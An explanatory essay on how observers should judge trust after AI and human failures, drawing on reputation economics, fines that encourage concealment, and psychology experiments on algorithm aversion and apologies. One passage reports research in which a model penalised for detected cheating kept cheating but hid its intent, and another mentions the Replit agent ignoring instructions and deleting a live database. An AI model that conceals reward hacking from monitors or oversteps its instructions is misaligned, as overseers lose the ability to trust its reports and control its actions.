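The secretive developer fails four times as often but appears to fail half as often. Dividing published failures by the 10,000 tasks does not correct this unless the observer also knows what share of failures each developer publishes.

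If customers go by the published counts, the open developer can match its rival's 40 either by halving its failure rate, which may take years of engineering, or by publishing half as many failures, which takes no engineering. Customers who choose the developer with fewer published failures are therefore rewarding concealment, even if they think they are rewarding quality.

An auditor can estimate the share of failures a developer publishes by finding some independently and checking how many are on the developer's list. If an auditor finds 20 failures at the secretive developer and only two are on its list, the developer probably publishes around 10% of its failures, so the 40 it has published would mean a total of about 400. With only two matches, this estimate is rough. The estimated total will also be too low if the auditor tends to find the same conspicuous failures that the developer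 publishes.

Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies reputation when a firm can easily erase its bad results. In this model, an honest firm always supplies high quality and erases nothing, while an opportunistic one chooses its quality and may erase the evidence. Customers see the results that remain, but not how many are missing or how old the firm is. They know that an opportunist's record would also look spotless, so they can take reassurance only from a record's length.

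A firm with a short clean record therefore gets little trust. It may eventually earn a lot of trust, but for firms that expect to exist for a long time, building that reputation takes so long that it uses up nearly all the benefit. This happens even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunists. A firm's promise never to erase anything is also worth little if customers doubt it even slightly. Pei mentions eBay, where 99.3% of reviews are positive although many buyers are dissatisfied.

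This gives a young AI developer a reason to let someone else keep its record. If customers know that the developer cannot delete a failure, they can learn something about its quality from a short clean record.

### Punishing a failure that proves nothing

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) show that it can be rational to punish even when nobody believes that anyone cheated. They study a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each member sees only the market price, not how much the others produce, and the price may fall because someone overproduced or because demand was weak.

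The members of the cartel agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all abandon their production limits for a fixed time and earn less, then go back to cooperating. With a suitable trigger price and length of punishment, overproducing doesn't pay, because the extra profit is no larger than the cost of making a price war more likely. Every member can work out that nobody overproduces, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak, and nobody's opinion of anyone else changes.

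Cartel members have to punish low prices with a price war even when they trust one another. If they didn't, each member could overproduce without risk, and the trust would no longer be justified. In an example that roughly matches estimates for American railways in the 1880s, a price war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

A regulator can use a cartel's logic to protect customers rather than harm them. Suppose proper checks cost an AI developer $1 million a quarter and reduce the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 2%. The regulator can see incidents but can't see whether the developer ran the checks, so it fines the developer for each serious incident. Skipping the checks saves $1 million but raises the chance of a fine by eight percentage points, so any fine above $12.5 million makes checking worthwhile.

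If the regulator sets the fine at $13 million, every sensible developer does the checks. An incident is then bad luck, and a well-informed observer should not think worse of the developer's care. The regulator still has to collect the fine, because developers that expect to be let off will stop checking.

Under this policy, careful developers pay an average of $260,000 a quarter for accidents they could not have prevented. The case for fining them depends on the regulator being unable to tell them apart from careless developers. If the regulator can inspect the checks directly, it can fine only the developers that omit them.

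The cartel's punishments also end, which matters for incentives. Wolitzky describes a model in which a breakdown proves that a firm's current quality is low. Its reputation falls to zero, and it never invests in quality again. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) describes a similar problem. Few people want to deal with a party that has a bad name, so it has little chance to show that it has improved and may rationally not try. A suspension that ends when a developer passes an inspection gives it a reason to improve, which a permanent boycott does not, though the boycott may frighten other developers into taking care.

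### How fines can teach concealment

So far the regulator has learned of every incident. Suppose instead that a developer can hide incidents and that 30% of hidden incidents are discovered. If the fine is a flat $13 million, the developer pays all of it when it reports an incident but only $3.9 million on average when it hides one, so it will hide them. It will also skip the checks, because skipping them saves $1 million and now adds only about $310,000 a quarter in expected fines.

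The obvious response is a bigger fine, but it solves only half of the problem:

| Fine for a reported incident | Fine for a hidden incident that comes to light | Average cost of hiding | Does the developer report? | Does it do the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $13 million | $3.9 million | No | No |
| $45 million | $45 million | $13.5 million | No | Yes |
| $13 million | $45 million | $13.5 million | Yes | Yes |

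Under a flat fine of any size, a company can expect to pay less by hiding an incident than by reporting it, because a hidden incident may never come to light. The regulator gets both care and disclosure only if the penalty for hiding an incident is more than three times the penalty for reporting one. If hidden incidents almost never come to light, the penalty needed may be more than a company could pay, and the regulator would do better to spend money on finding hidden incidents. Hospitals that want staff to report errors face a similar problem.

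Leniency towards developers that admit mistakes encourages disclosure, but full forgiveness weakens the incentive to prevent mistakes. With no fine for a reported incident, the developer in the table would report everything and do no checks. A reduced penalty works better, as long as it is high enough to deter carelessness. Observers can apply the same principle without a regulator. A customer might ask for extra testing after an admitted failure and cancel the contract after a concealed one.

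Training an AI system not to cheat can similarly lead it to conceal its cheating. Hochberg models an AI agent that earns a reward for completing tasks but loses the reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. If the monitor catches concealed cheating less often than open cheating, and concealment takes little effort, training may favor concealment. Detected cheating then falls, and the developer may think it has solved the problem. In one experiment that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a model when a second model caught it cheating. The first model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

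In Hochberg's model, the penalty for cheating restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. On tasks that seem impossible, honest work earns no reward, and a larger penalty increases the advantage of concealed over open cheating. The developer can avoid this by removing the reward for all cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that makes it possible, or by rewarding the agent for honestly reporting that it cannot do the task. The developer has to spot-check such reports, or the agent may claim that difficult tasks are impossible.

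Hochberg's results come from a simple model, and real training may differ. They still give observers reason to be suspicious when a developer starts penalising detected misbehaviour and then announces that it has fallen. A second monitor that was not used in training would provide better evidence.

### Experts who are afraid of looking bad

Concern for reputation can make even an honest expert give worse advice. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, model a case in which this concern destroys all the value of the expert's services. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, and Wolitzky both explain the effect with the example of a car mechanic.

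Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic has done before, but not whether they were necessary.

Suppose 10% of mechanics are bad, and a motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 3 from the wrong one. An honest mechanic replaces the engine half the time and a bad one every time, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A motorist should stay away if the chance of a bad mechanic is above 50%, even if good mechanics are always honest. That chance is 47% after three new engines in a row and 64% after four.

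A fourth new engine would therefore end the business. A good mechanic who has just replaced three engines will be tempted to do a useless tune-up on the next car, even if it needs a new engine, because a bad mechanic would never do a tune-up. Motorists foresee this and stay away after three new engines. But then the third engine ends the business, so the mechanic will be tempted to avoid replacing that one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier engine, back to the first. In the strictest version of the model, a mechanic who cares enough about future business never gets a customer, although 90% of mechanics are good.

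An AI evaluator could face the same temptation. If people suspect it of passing every system to please developers, an honest evaluator that has passed ten safe systems in a row might fail an eleventh safe one to prove its independence. Whether this is likely depends on how closely the evaluator's situation matches the mechanic's.

Developers that are legally required to have their systems tested can't stay away, as the mechanic's customers can. Large AI developers will also need evaluations for years, while each of the mechanic's customers comes only once, and Ely and Välimäki show that the losses are avoidable when everyone involved has long-term aims. An evaluator can also publish its test cases and the system's answers so that other experts can check the verdict. Letting the public find out later how the system performed isn't enough, because Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists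 when customers get information about the results of repairs, unless that information is perfectly accurate. But they also find that the problem can disappear if experts committed to honesty are common enough, or if the expert can show good faith through a visible and costly gesture.

The model therefore fits best where evaluation is voluntary, clients are occasional, and the evaluator keeps its evidence secret. Even there, an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a more ordinary reason to distort its verdicts, and that reason favours leniency. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* found that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emissions testing firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. They also considered how often a firm failed other people's cars.

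Public reaction to mistakes can make evaluators stricter. People usually hear when a system that passed a test later causes harm, but seldom when an evaluator wrongly fails a safe system, because that system may never reach the market. An evaluator that expects punishment only for wrongful passes can protect itself by failing more systems, without getting better at telling safe ones from dangerous ones. To judge its skill, observers need to know how often it makes each kind of error.

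## Experiments on people who see an algorithm err

The calculations so far cover how observers should react to a failure. Psychologists have studied how people actually react, usually by letting them watch an algorithm make mistakes and then asking whether they still want to use it. Their best-known finding is algorithm aversion. The original data support a narrower conclusion than that the public overreacts when machines err, though people often cite the finding as proof of this.

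### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies with about 2,400 people for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw application data from real past students, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast each student's eventual success as a percentile of the class. The researchers had built a statistical model to forecast the same percentiles from the same data.

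Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also learned the right answers. A third made its own forecasts and saw the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then forecast results for ten more students, after choosing whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

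Every group would have earned more by choosing the model. In the three studies that used student forecasts, the humans' error was 15% to 29% higher than the model's. In the other two, online participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and the humans' error was 90% to 97% higher. Yet in all four studies that compared the groups, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing the human perform, and make larger mistakes, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

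Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. Even that 83% were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in the smaller airline study this difference could have been due to chance. Pride in one's own forecasts does not fully explain the result, because the effect remained in a study where the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts.

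### Whether the beliefs or the choices were wrong

In the first study, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how often the model's forecasts and their own would land within five percentiles of the actual result. Average earnings show the actual rates, because each forecast within that range earned $1 out of a possible $10.

| What people had seen | Their estimate for the model | Their estimate for themselves |
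|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| **Actual rate** | **18%** | **14%** |

People who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to succeed 47% of the time, or about seven hits in 15 forecasts. Those who watched the model would typically have seen two or three hits, and they estimated its success rate at 28%. On this measure, seeing the model's mistakes made people's estimates more accurate, though still too high.

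People learned less from their own mistakes than from the model's. Practising alone lowered their estimate of their own success from 37% to 27%, which closed 42% of the gap between their estimate and the true figure. Watching the model closed 64% of the same gap for the model. In the study with a stranger's forecasts, people corrected 27% of their overestimate of the stranger and 44% of their overestimate of the model.

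A wrong forecast by either the participant or the model is also evidence that students are hard to predict, so it should lower expectations of both. Participants barely made this connection. Those who had seen only their own failures still expected the model to succeed 48% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's failures, and none of their own results, expected to succeed 33% of the time themselves, compared with 28% for the model. A company makes the same mistake if it drops an AI tool after an error and buys another that it has never tested, even though the task may be what caused the error.

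People who had seen both forecasters estimated the model's lead at five percentage points, close to its real lead of four. Their estimates implied that choosing the model would earn them about 50 cents more on average. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform bet on the human most of the time. The error in this group seems to lie more in how people chose a forecaster than in how they updated their estimates.

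Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. In the larger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes belief-based aversion, which comes from a low opinion of an algorithm's ability, from preference-based aversion, in which people dislike using an algorithm even when they think it as able as a human. The aversion of people who saw both forecasters looks more preference-based. Antoniou's own experiment found no aversion. Participants who judged whether answers to economic questions were correct did not systematically favour those from human economists over those from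 chatbots, but they had not first watched a chatbot fail.

Dietvorst and colleagues collected the belief data after the choice, so people may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had done. That would have made those who bet on themselves rate the model lower, so it cannot explain why the group that saw both forecasters rated it higher. A more serious problem with the belief data is that a different measure does show an overreaction. In the larger airline study, the model missed a state's rank by about 4.4 places on average. The control group expected it to miss by 5.1 places, and people who had seen both forecasters expected 6.5. Their beliefs still favoured the model, because they expected to miss by about 8.3 places themselves.

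The same people greatly overestimated how often the model would be exactly right. The control group thought it would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen both forecasters thought 16, but it got only six. People can evidently judge a system's typical error too harshly and still expect it to be perfect too often.

A sharp loss of trust after an AI system's first visible mistake may correct an inflated expectation. Showing that it is an overreaction requires knowing what people expected before the mistake and how often the system fails.

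### Where the aversion weakens or disappears

People do not generally start out hostile to algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave people identical advice that seemed to come from either an algorithm or other people. When guessing a person's weight from a photograph, participants moved 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 30% towards other people's. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. In a version of the airline task, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own.

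None of these people had seen the algorithm make a mistake, so the results fit those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose control groups also either preferred the model or were indifferent. They do not fit the popular claim that people distrust algorithms in general. Specialists also tended to expect distrust. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict how people would respond to the advice on romantic attraction, and on average the researchers expected aversion.

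Evidence on how people react immediately after an algorithm errs is mixed. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked people to forecast water levels and stack sandbags against a flood over ten rounds. Some received advice from an algorithm, and others received the same numerical advice from a human expert. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The other nine forecasts were good.

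Leffrang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how much people changed their use of advice after the bad forecast. Between the second round and the last, use of the algorithm grew by about 0.3 more than use of the expert, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

The finding of no immediate difference is weak because the analysis included only 87 people. The data are compatible with a gap of about a quarter of the scale in either direction, which is large relative to the average use of advice, 0.36. The design may also have softened the reaction. Participants could see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods and judge one bad forecast against it, whereas most people who read about an AI failure have no such track record.

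*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which participants forecast hospital operations with the help of good advice, then got bad advice partway through. After the bad advice, participants with a computer adviser reduced their use of advice more than those with a human adviser.

Renier and colleagues had people read about an algorithm or a person wrongly rejecting a man for a job or a mortgage. Readers found the algorithm's error less acceptable than the person's and felt more negatively about it, but they blamed the algorithm less. The pattern was the same for mild and severe errors, and whether or not readers had learned that the algorithm outperformed humans. They seem to have reacted to the individual case and made little use of the information about overall performance.

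People may judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's partly because the algorithm is new to the job. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people. In one, a college tested either its admissions officer or its admissions algorithm on old applications, and the one tested missed 16 of 30 students who later failed to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was on a six-point scale. When the college had traditionally relied on humans, the algorithm's errors scored 5.0 and the human's 4.2. When it had traditionally relied on algorithms, the scores were closer, at 4.9 and 4.6.

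Tariq and colleagues treat this as a bias in favour of the status quo, but some of it could be reasonable. They told participants that the conventional method had been in use for ten years and was used by 85% of similar institutions. Participants may have inferred that it had a long and acceptable record. If so, the same failures should reduce their trust in it less. That inference is only a guess, since a college can use a bad method for ten years without checking it.

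Two psychologists who disagree about whether people are averse to AI may both have good data, because people's preference depends on the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations, which means about 61% of people in one group would score above the other group's average. In all other situations people preferred humans, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 69% on the same measure.

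This analysis covers preferences between AI and humans in general, so the 0.50 does not measure the effect of seeing a mistake. A visible mistake could still help explain that figure by lowering people's opinion of what the AI can do. Many of the experiments also use fixed forecasts or short written advice. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers do not yet know how well people adjust their trust over repeated, natural conversations. A chatbot's answers contain more clues to its competence than a bare number does, but fluent, confident wording can also hide a mistake.

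### Blatant mistakes

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments in which people were less likely to rely on algorithms after seeing them make blatant mistakes, defined as mistakes that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot, both for a model that made numerical estimates and for a large language model that solved reasoning problems.

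After a blatant mistake, people avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm. One experiment repeated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the original finding. If so, some of what looks like prejudice against machines is a more general reaction to errors that look foolish.

People cannot react to errors they do not notice, so this reaction is partly unavoidable. But it lets developers gain trust with little improvement in reliability. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 tasks, and ordinary users can recognise 20 of them. If the developer removes those 20, the failure rate falls by only a fifth, but users who cannot check the other answers will see a system that never seems to fail. The remaining 80 errors may be more dangerous than the 20 removed, because users will act on those answers without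 noticing the mistakes.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that at first seems to conflict with this. The researchers showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The errors were in the simplest diagrams for some participants and in the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The rules made it in their interest to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

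More errors led to lower bids, but bids did not differ significantly between errors in easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and errors in hard ones (25 cents). This is compatible with the finding by Müller-Trede and colleagues, who compared obvious errors with ones that were hard to spot. In the diagram experiment, participants could see the intended result for every task, so an error in a complex diagram was about as noticeable as one in a simple diagram. Whether people notice an error may matter more than how difficult the task is.

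The bids also suggest that people can react too little to a high error rate. A bidder who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and expected the new diagrams to be similar, should have bid about 42 cents after seeing one error in ten and 25 cents after seeing five. The average bids were 27 and 21 cents, a difference of 6 cents instead of about 17. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, and doubts about their own skill probably lowered all the bids, but this explains only part of why the difference was so small.

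### What an easy error says about hard tasks

When someone fails at an easy task, other people usually conclude that the person would also fail at a hard one. Suppose an observer thinks someone has a 50% chance of failing a difficult physics problem. Suppose also that 10% of people who would fail the problem get a simple arithmetic question wrong, compared with 0.5% of those who would solve it. The likelihood ratio is 20, so a wrong answer to the arithmetic question raises the chance that the person would fail the physics problem from 50% to 95%.

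AI abilities are much less even. Anthis and colleagues describe systems that can summarise vast amounts of text but fail to count the letters in common words. If the arithmetic mistake is made by 6% of the AI systems that would fail the physics problem and 4% of those that would solve it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The same mistake then raises the chance of failure from 50% to 60%.

People tend to apply the human pattern to AI anyway. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people also seem to use their own eyesight to judge what an AI system can see, and they underestimate the reliability of detectors that fail on images that humans find easy.

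An error on an easy task is still good evidence about a hard task in some cases, most clearly when the hard task is made up of many easy steps. If a model makes a slip in one step out of 1,000, a calculation with 200 steps has about an 18% chance of containing at least one slip. At one slip in 100 steps, the chance is 87%. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts show how an elementary mistake, a sign error, can invalidate research-level mathematics. A test of whether a model keeps track of signs would be better evidence about its long derivations than a test of whether it can count letters.

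An obvious error in published work, like a reference to a nonexistent paper, suggests that nobody checked the work. That casts doubt on the developer's difficult results too, even if the model is no worse than the observer thought.

Solving an extremely hard problem also doesn't show that a system can handle easy ones, and someone who assumes it does will be unprepared when the system fails at something simple. The safest evidence of how a system will do on a task is its performance on that task, or on others that past results show to be closely related.

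### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

People may give up on algorithms partly because they expect the same mistake to happen again. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster, participants rated the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but they thought the human was better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich and colleagues also linked algorithm aversion to the belief that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes.

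If the belief is true, a stronger reaction makes sense, because an error that will recur is better evidence of future performance than one the forecaster will correct. The belief was true of the model in these studies, which never changed. But the humans hardly learned either. In the study where everyone saw both forecasters, participants missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the paid round. They could not have improved during the paid round, because they got no feedback until it was over.

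In an experiment by Berger and colleagues, cited by Leffrang and colleagues, people relied more on an algorithm after they had seen it improve. Modern AI systems usually improve in large part because the developer retrains the model or changes the product around it, so a user who corrects a chatbot has not necessarily corrected it for anyone else. If the same failure doesn't return in the next version, that is therefore better evidence of learning than the chatbot accepting the correction.

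Researchers have tried many other ways of reducing algorithm aversion. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found that these methods had an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The methods they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

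These remedies make people more willing to use an algorithm, which helps only if the algorithm is good. A message about how many people found a system useful could increase the use of a bad system as easily as a good one. In the forecasting studies, the researchers knew that the model was better, so more use meant better decisions, but the public seldom knows whether a new AI product is better. Showing users the error rates of the system and of the human alternative would be fairer, because it gives them a reason to use the system less when its record is poor.

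### When one system's failure counts against another

People also hold one AI system's failure against other AI systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on this with 3,724 participants, mostly using examples from government. It describes a real case in which a system in Arkansas wrongly cut disabled people's hours of care. Participants learned of a failure by an algorithm or a person, then judged a different algorithm or person. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

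Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than they are. When participants rated how far they belonged to the same group as various decision-makers, they gave humans an average of 5.3 on a seven-point scale and algorithms 1.9. If all algorithms seem alike, people may take the failure of one as evidence about all of them. Longoni and colleagues warn that this can make people less willing to apply for public services, so a faulty system in one office may lead people to miss benefits that a sound system elsewhere would have granted.

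The four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) also found that people generalise more broadly from AI errors than from comparable human errors. The paper offers a different explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from errors. This belief explains why someone would expect the failed system to fail again. It explains distrust of a second system only if people also assume that system has the same weakness, so the two explanations may work together.

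Neither set of experiments proves that people are wrong to generalise more from AI systems than from humans, since two copies of one model are more alike than any two clerks. Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies develop their own or buy them from different companies. That argument is weaker if the companies all built their products on the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt for different uses.

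How much one system's failure should lower trust in another depends on how likely the two are to share its cause. Suppose one company's chatbot reveals private customer data, and an observer had previously put the chance that another company's chatbot has this flaw at 5%. That chance rises to 100% if the two chatbots share the cause and stays at 5% if they don't. The figures in the middle column of this table are invented but plausible.

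| What the two chatbots have in common | Chance that they share the cause | New chance that the second has the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 60% | 62% |
| The same developer and release tests, but different models | 20% | 24% |
| Some of the same training data | 5% | 10% |
| Nothing relevant | 0% | 5% |

If the two chatbots share a base model, the news should make the observer about 12 times as worried about the second one. If the two products have nothing relevant in common, it should make no difference, even though both are "AI". Someone who reacts equally in all four cases will worry far too much about some products and far too little about others.

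Finding the cause can quickly change the figures. If the first company connected its chatbot to the wrong database, other products on the same base model are no more suspect than before, but if the model memorised private data during training, every product that uses it is suspect. The database deletion on Replit had both kinds of cause. The agent ignored its instructions, which is a reason to worry about other products that run on the same model. It also had access to a live database, which is a reason to check the permissions of agents on any model.

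A shared release process can matter even if the second chatbot does not have the flaw. If an evaluator passed both chatbots with a test that should have caught the leak, the second one's pass is now weak evidence that it does not leak. An observer who relied on that pass should ask for a better test.

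## Experiments on apologies, explanations and recovered trust

After a visible mistake, the party responsible usually apologises, explains or promises to do better. Psychologists have tested which of these responses restore trust. Whether an observer should trust the party again depends on whether it has become less likely to fail.

### Admitting or denying a fault

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to act as managers hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched an interview in which the recruiter raised a complaint from the candidate's last job that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Half heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and half that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office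 politics.

An apology generally worked better than a denial when the charge was ignorance, but worse when it was deliberate deceit. The effect was largest for ratings of her integrity, where the regression coefficients imply that the benefit of apologising instead of denying was about 1.8 standard deviations greater after the charge of ignorance than after the charge of deceit. The difference was about 0.8 for willingness to hire her, and ratings of her competence showed no significant effect of this kind. Neither response fully repaired trust, which generally stayed below the level that a separate group of 71 students had reported before hearing the accusation.

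In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. The same pattern appeared but was weaker, and students trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said. But when the ruling found her guilty of deliberate deceit, a candidate who had falsely denied it scored hardly worse on most measures than one who had confessed.

Kim and colleagues call this irrational. It is partly defensible as a belief, because a manager who knows that someone deliberately falsified a tax return already has strong evidence of dishonesty, and a false denial adds little. But treating people this way is a mistake because it rewards lying, just as a flat fine rewards hiding incidents.

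A denial should also reassure managers very little. Suppose half of accused candidates are guilty, and all the innocent ones and 80% of the guilty ones deny the charge. Out of 100 candidates, 50 innocent and 40 guilty ones deny it, so a denial lowers the chance of guilt only from 50% to 44%.

### Why one lie counts for more than one error

Kim and colleagues explain their results with a 1979 theory by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. People assume that a skilled person may perform well or badly, depending on effort and circumstances, but that an unskilled person cannot perform well. One success is therefore strong evidence of skill, while one failure is weak evidence against it. By contrast, people expect an honest person never to cheat and a dishonest person to behave honestly whenever honesty benefits them, so one dishonest act outweighs many honest ones.

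Psychologists call evidence diagnostic if it helps distinguish one kind of person from another, and a likelihood ratio measures how well it does so. Someone who apologizes for a mistake made out of ignorance admits to something that skilled people also do, and signals an intention to improve. But if the apology is for fraud, the person confirms having done something that people believe only a dishonest person would do.

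The assumption about honesty is sound if honest people hardly ever cheat or conceal. The assumption about skill is sound for judging whether someone can do a task at all. If an AI model has proved a difficult theorem without help, later failures do not change the fact that it can prove difficult theorems. But a customer choosing an accountant usually wants to know how often the accountant gets tax returns wrong, and every failure counts towards that rate. Someone who excuses each error because experts also make them is using evidence about ability to judge reliability.

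Both versions of the experiment used the same faulty tax return, so the candidate's prospects depended heavily on how other people described her motive. A developer that publishes a misleading test score has a similar interest in calling it an oversight.

An observer can check whether a developer's errors tend to make it look better. If innocent errors are equally likely to make the developer look better or worse, the chance that five in a row make it look better is one in 32. Such a run would justify suspicion but not prove deceit, because a developer that double-checks only its disappointing results would produce the same pattern.

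### Selfishness with and without lies

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) followed trust over seven rounds of a game with 262 participants. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned the partner's choice in every round, even if they had kept their money.

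The partner also lied to half of the participants, promising before each of the first two rounds to return $12. Before the third round, participants in each half received an apology, a promise that the partner would always return $9, both, or neither.

Trust recovered once the partner began to share, but it recovered less among people who had received the lies and no later message than among people who had received no messages. By the sixth round, the first group was 36 percentage points less likely than the second to pass the money. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that the gap would settle at 37 points in the long run, but they got that figure by extending a fitted curve beyond the game's seven rounds.

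The lies made people 35 percentage points more likely to pass in the second round, so more of the deceived participants handed over their money and got nothing back. Some of the lasting distrust may also be a reaction to that loss.

When the partner had not lied earlier, the promise raised the share of people who passed in the third round by 58 percentage points. This effect did not last, because people who had received no promise caught up as they watched the partner share. When the partner had lied, the promise raised the share by only about seven points. An apology alone did not significantly affect the recovery of trust.

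Both messages cost the partner nothing, and participants knew this. They could still test the promise, because they would find out within minutes whether the partner returned $9. The apology expressed regret about the past without committing the partner to anything.

Passing the money earns more on average than keeping it only if the chance of getting $9 back is above two-thirds. Before the sixth round, participants had seen two selfish choices and three fair ones. Someone who initially considered every rate of sharing equally likely would estimate a 57% chance of another fair choice and keep the money. The people who passed must have thought that the partner had changed and that the first two rounds were therefore a poor guide to the next one.

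However, people did not fully rely on that change. They became less willing to pass when the researchers announced the last round. They seem to have suspected that the partner was sharing only to keep the game profitable, and would stop when there were no later rounds to gain from.

### Robots that say sorry

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 university students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks. Their trust, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and trust rose to 65.6. In a second task, in which the robot counted bricks, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after a failure and rose to 61.8 after an apology.

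The robot did no work between the failure and the higher rating. Warmth, which covers qualities like friendliness, recovered most, but ratings of competence and consistency also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s in the first task. An apology could justify the higher ratings for friendliness, but it gave participants no reason to expect the next delivery to go better.

It is also unclear how much of the recovery the apology caused, because every participant received one. Participants' decisions suggest that they still paid attention to performance. After one failure, 90% would have given the robot another chance at a similar task, compared with 63% after two failures.

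A precise explanation may do little more for a user's trust than a vague one. In Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal's *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up because its gripper had not fully closed. Depending on the round, the robot ignored the failure, apologised because something "might have gone wrong", or named the cause and, where necessary, corrected the error.

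After misplaced pieces and failed grips, both kinds of apology led to significantly higher trust than silence. Naming and correcting the fault did not raise trust significantly more than the vague apology did, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference. Neither apology helped after a 15-second freeze. Many participants had assumed the pause was normal processing time, and may have learned from the apology that something was wrong.

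An apology raised participants' ratings of how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was, but it did not change how often the robot failed. The researchers had programmed both the failures and the responses. Some of the extra trust would be reasonable if the robot could detect its own errors, because a robot that reports its errors needs less supervision.

An explanation can also change how people judge later behaviour. Webb, Huang and colleagues (*When Robots Say No*, 2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help for 30 seconds. The robot told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Average trust fell to between 4 and 5 out of 10 in both groups, then recovered to 7.89 among players given the explanation and 6.21 among the others. The robot behaved identically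 in both groups after the refusal.

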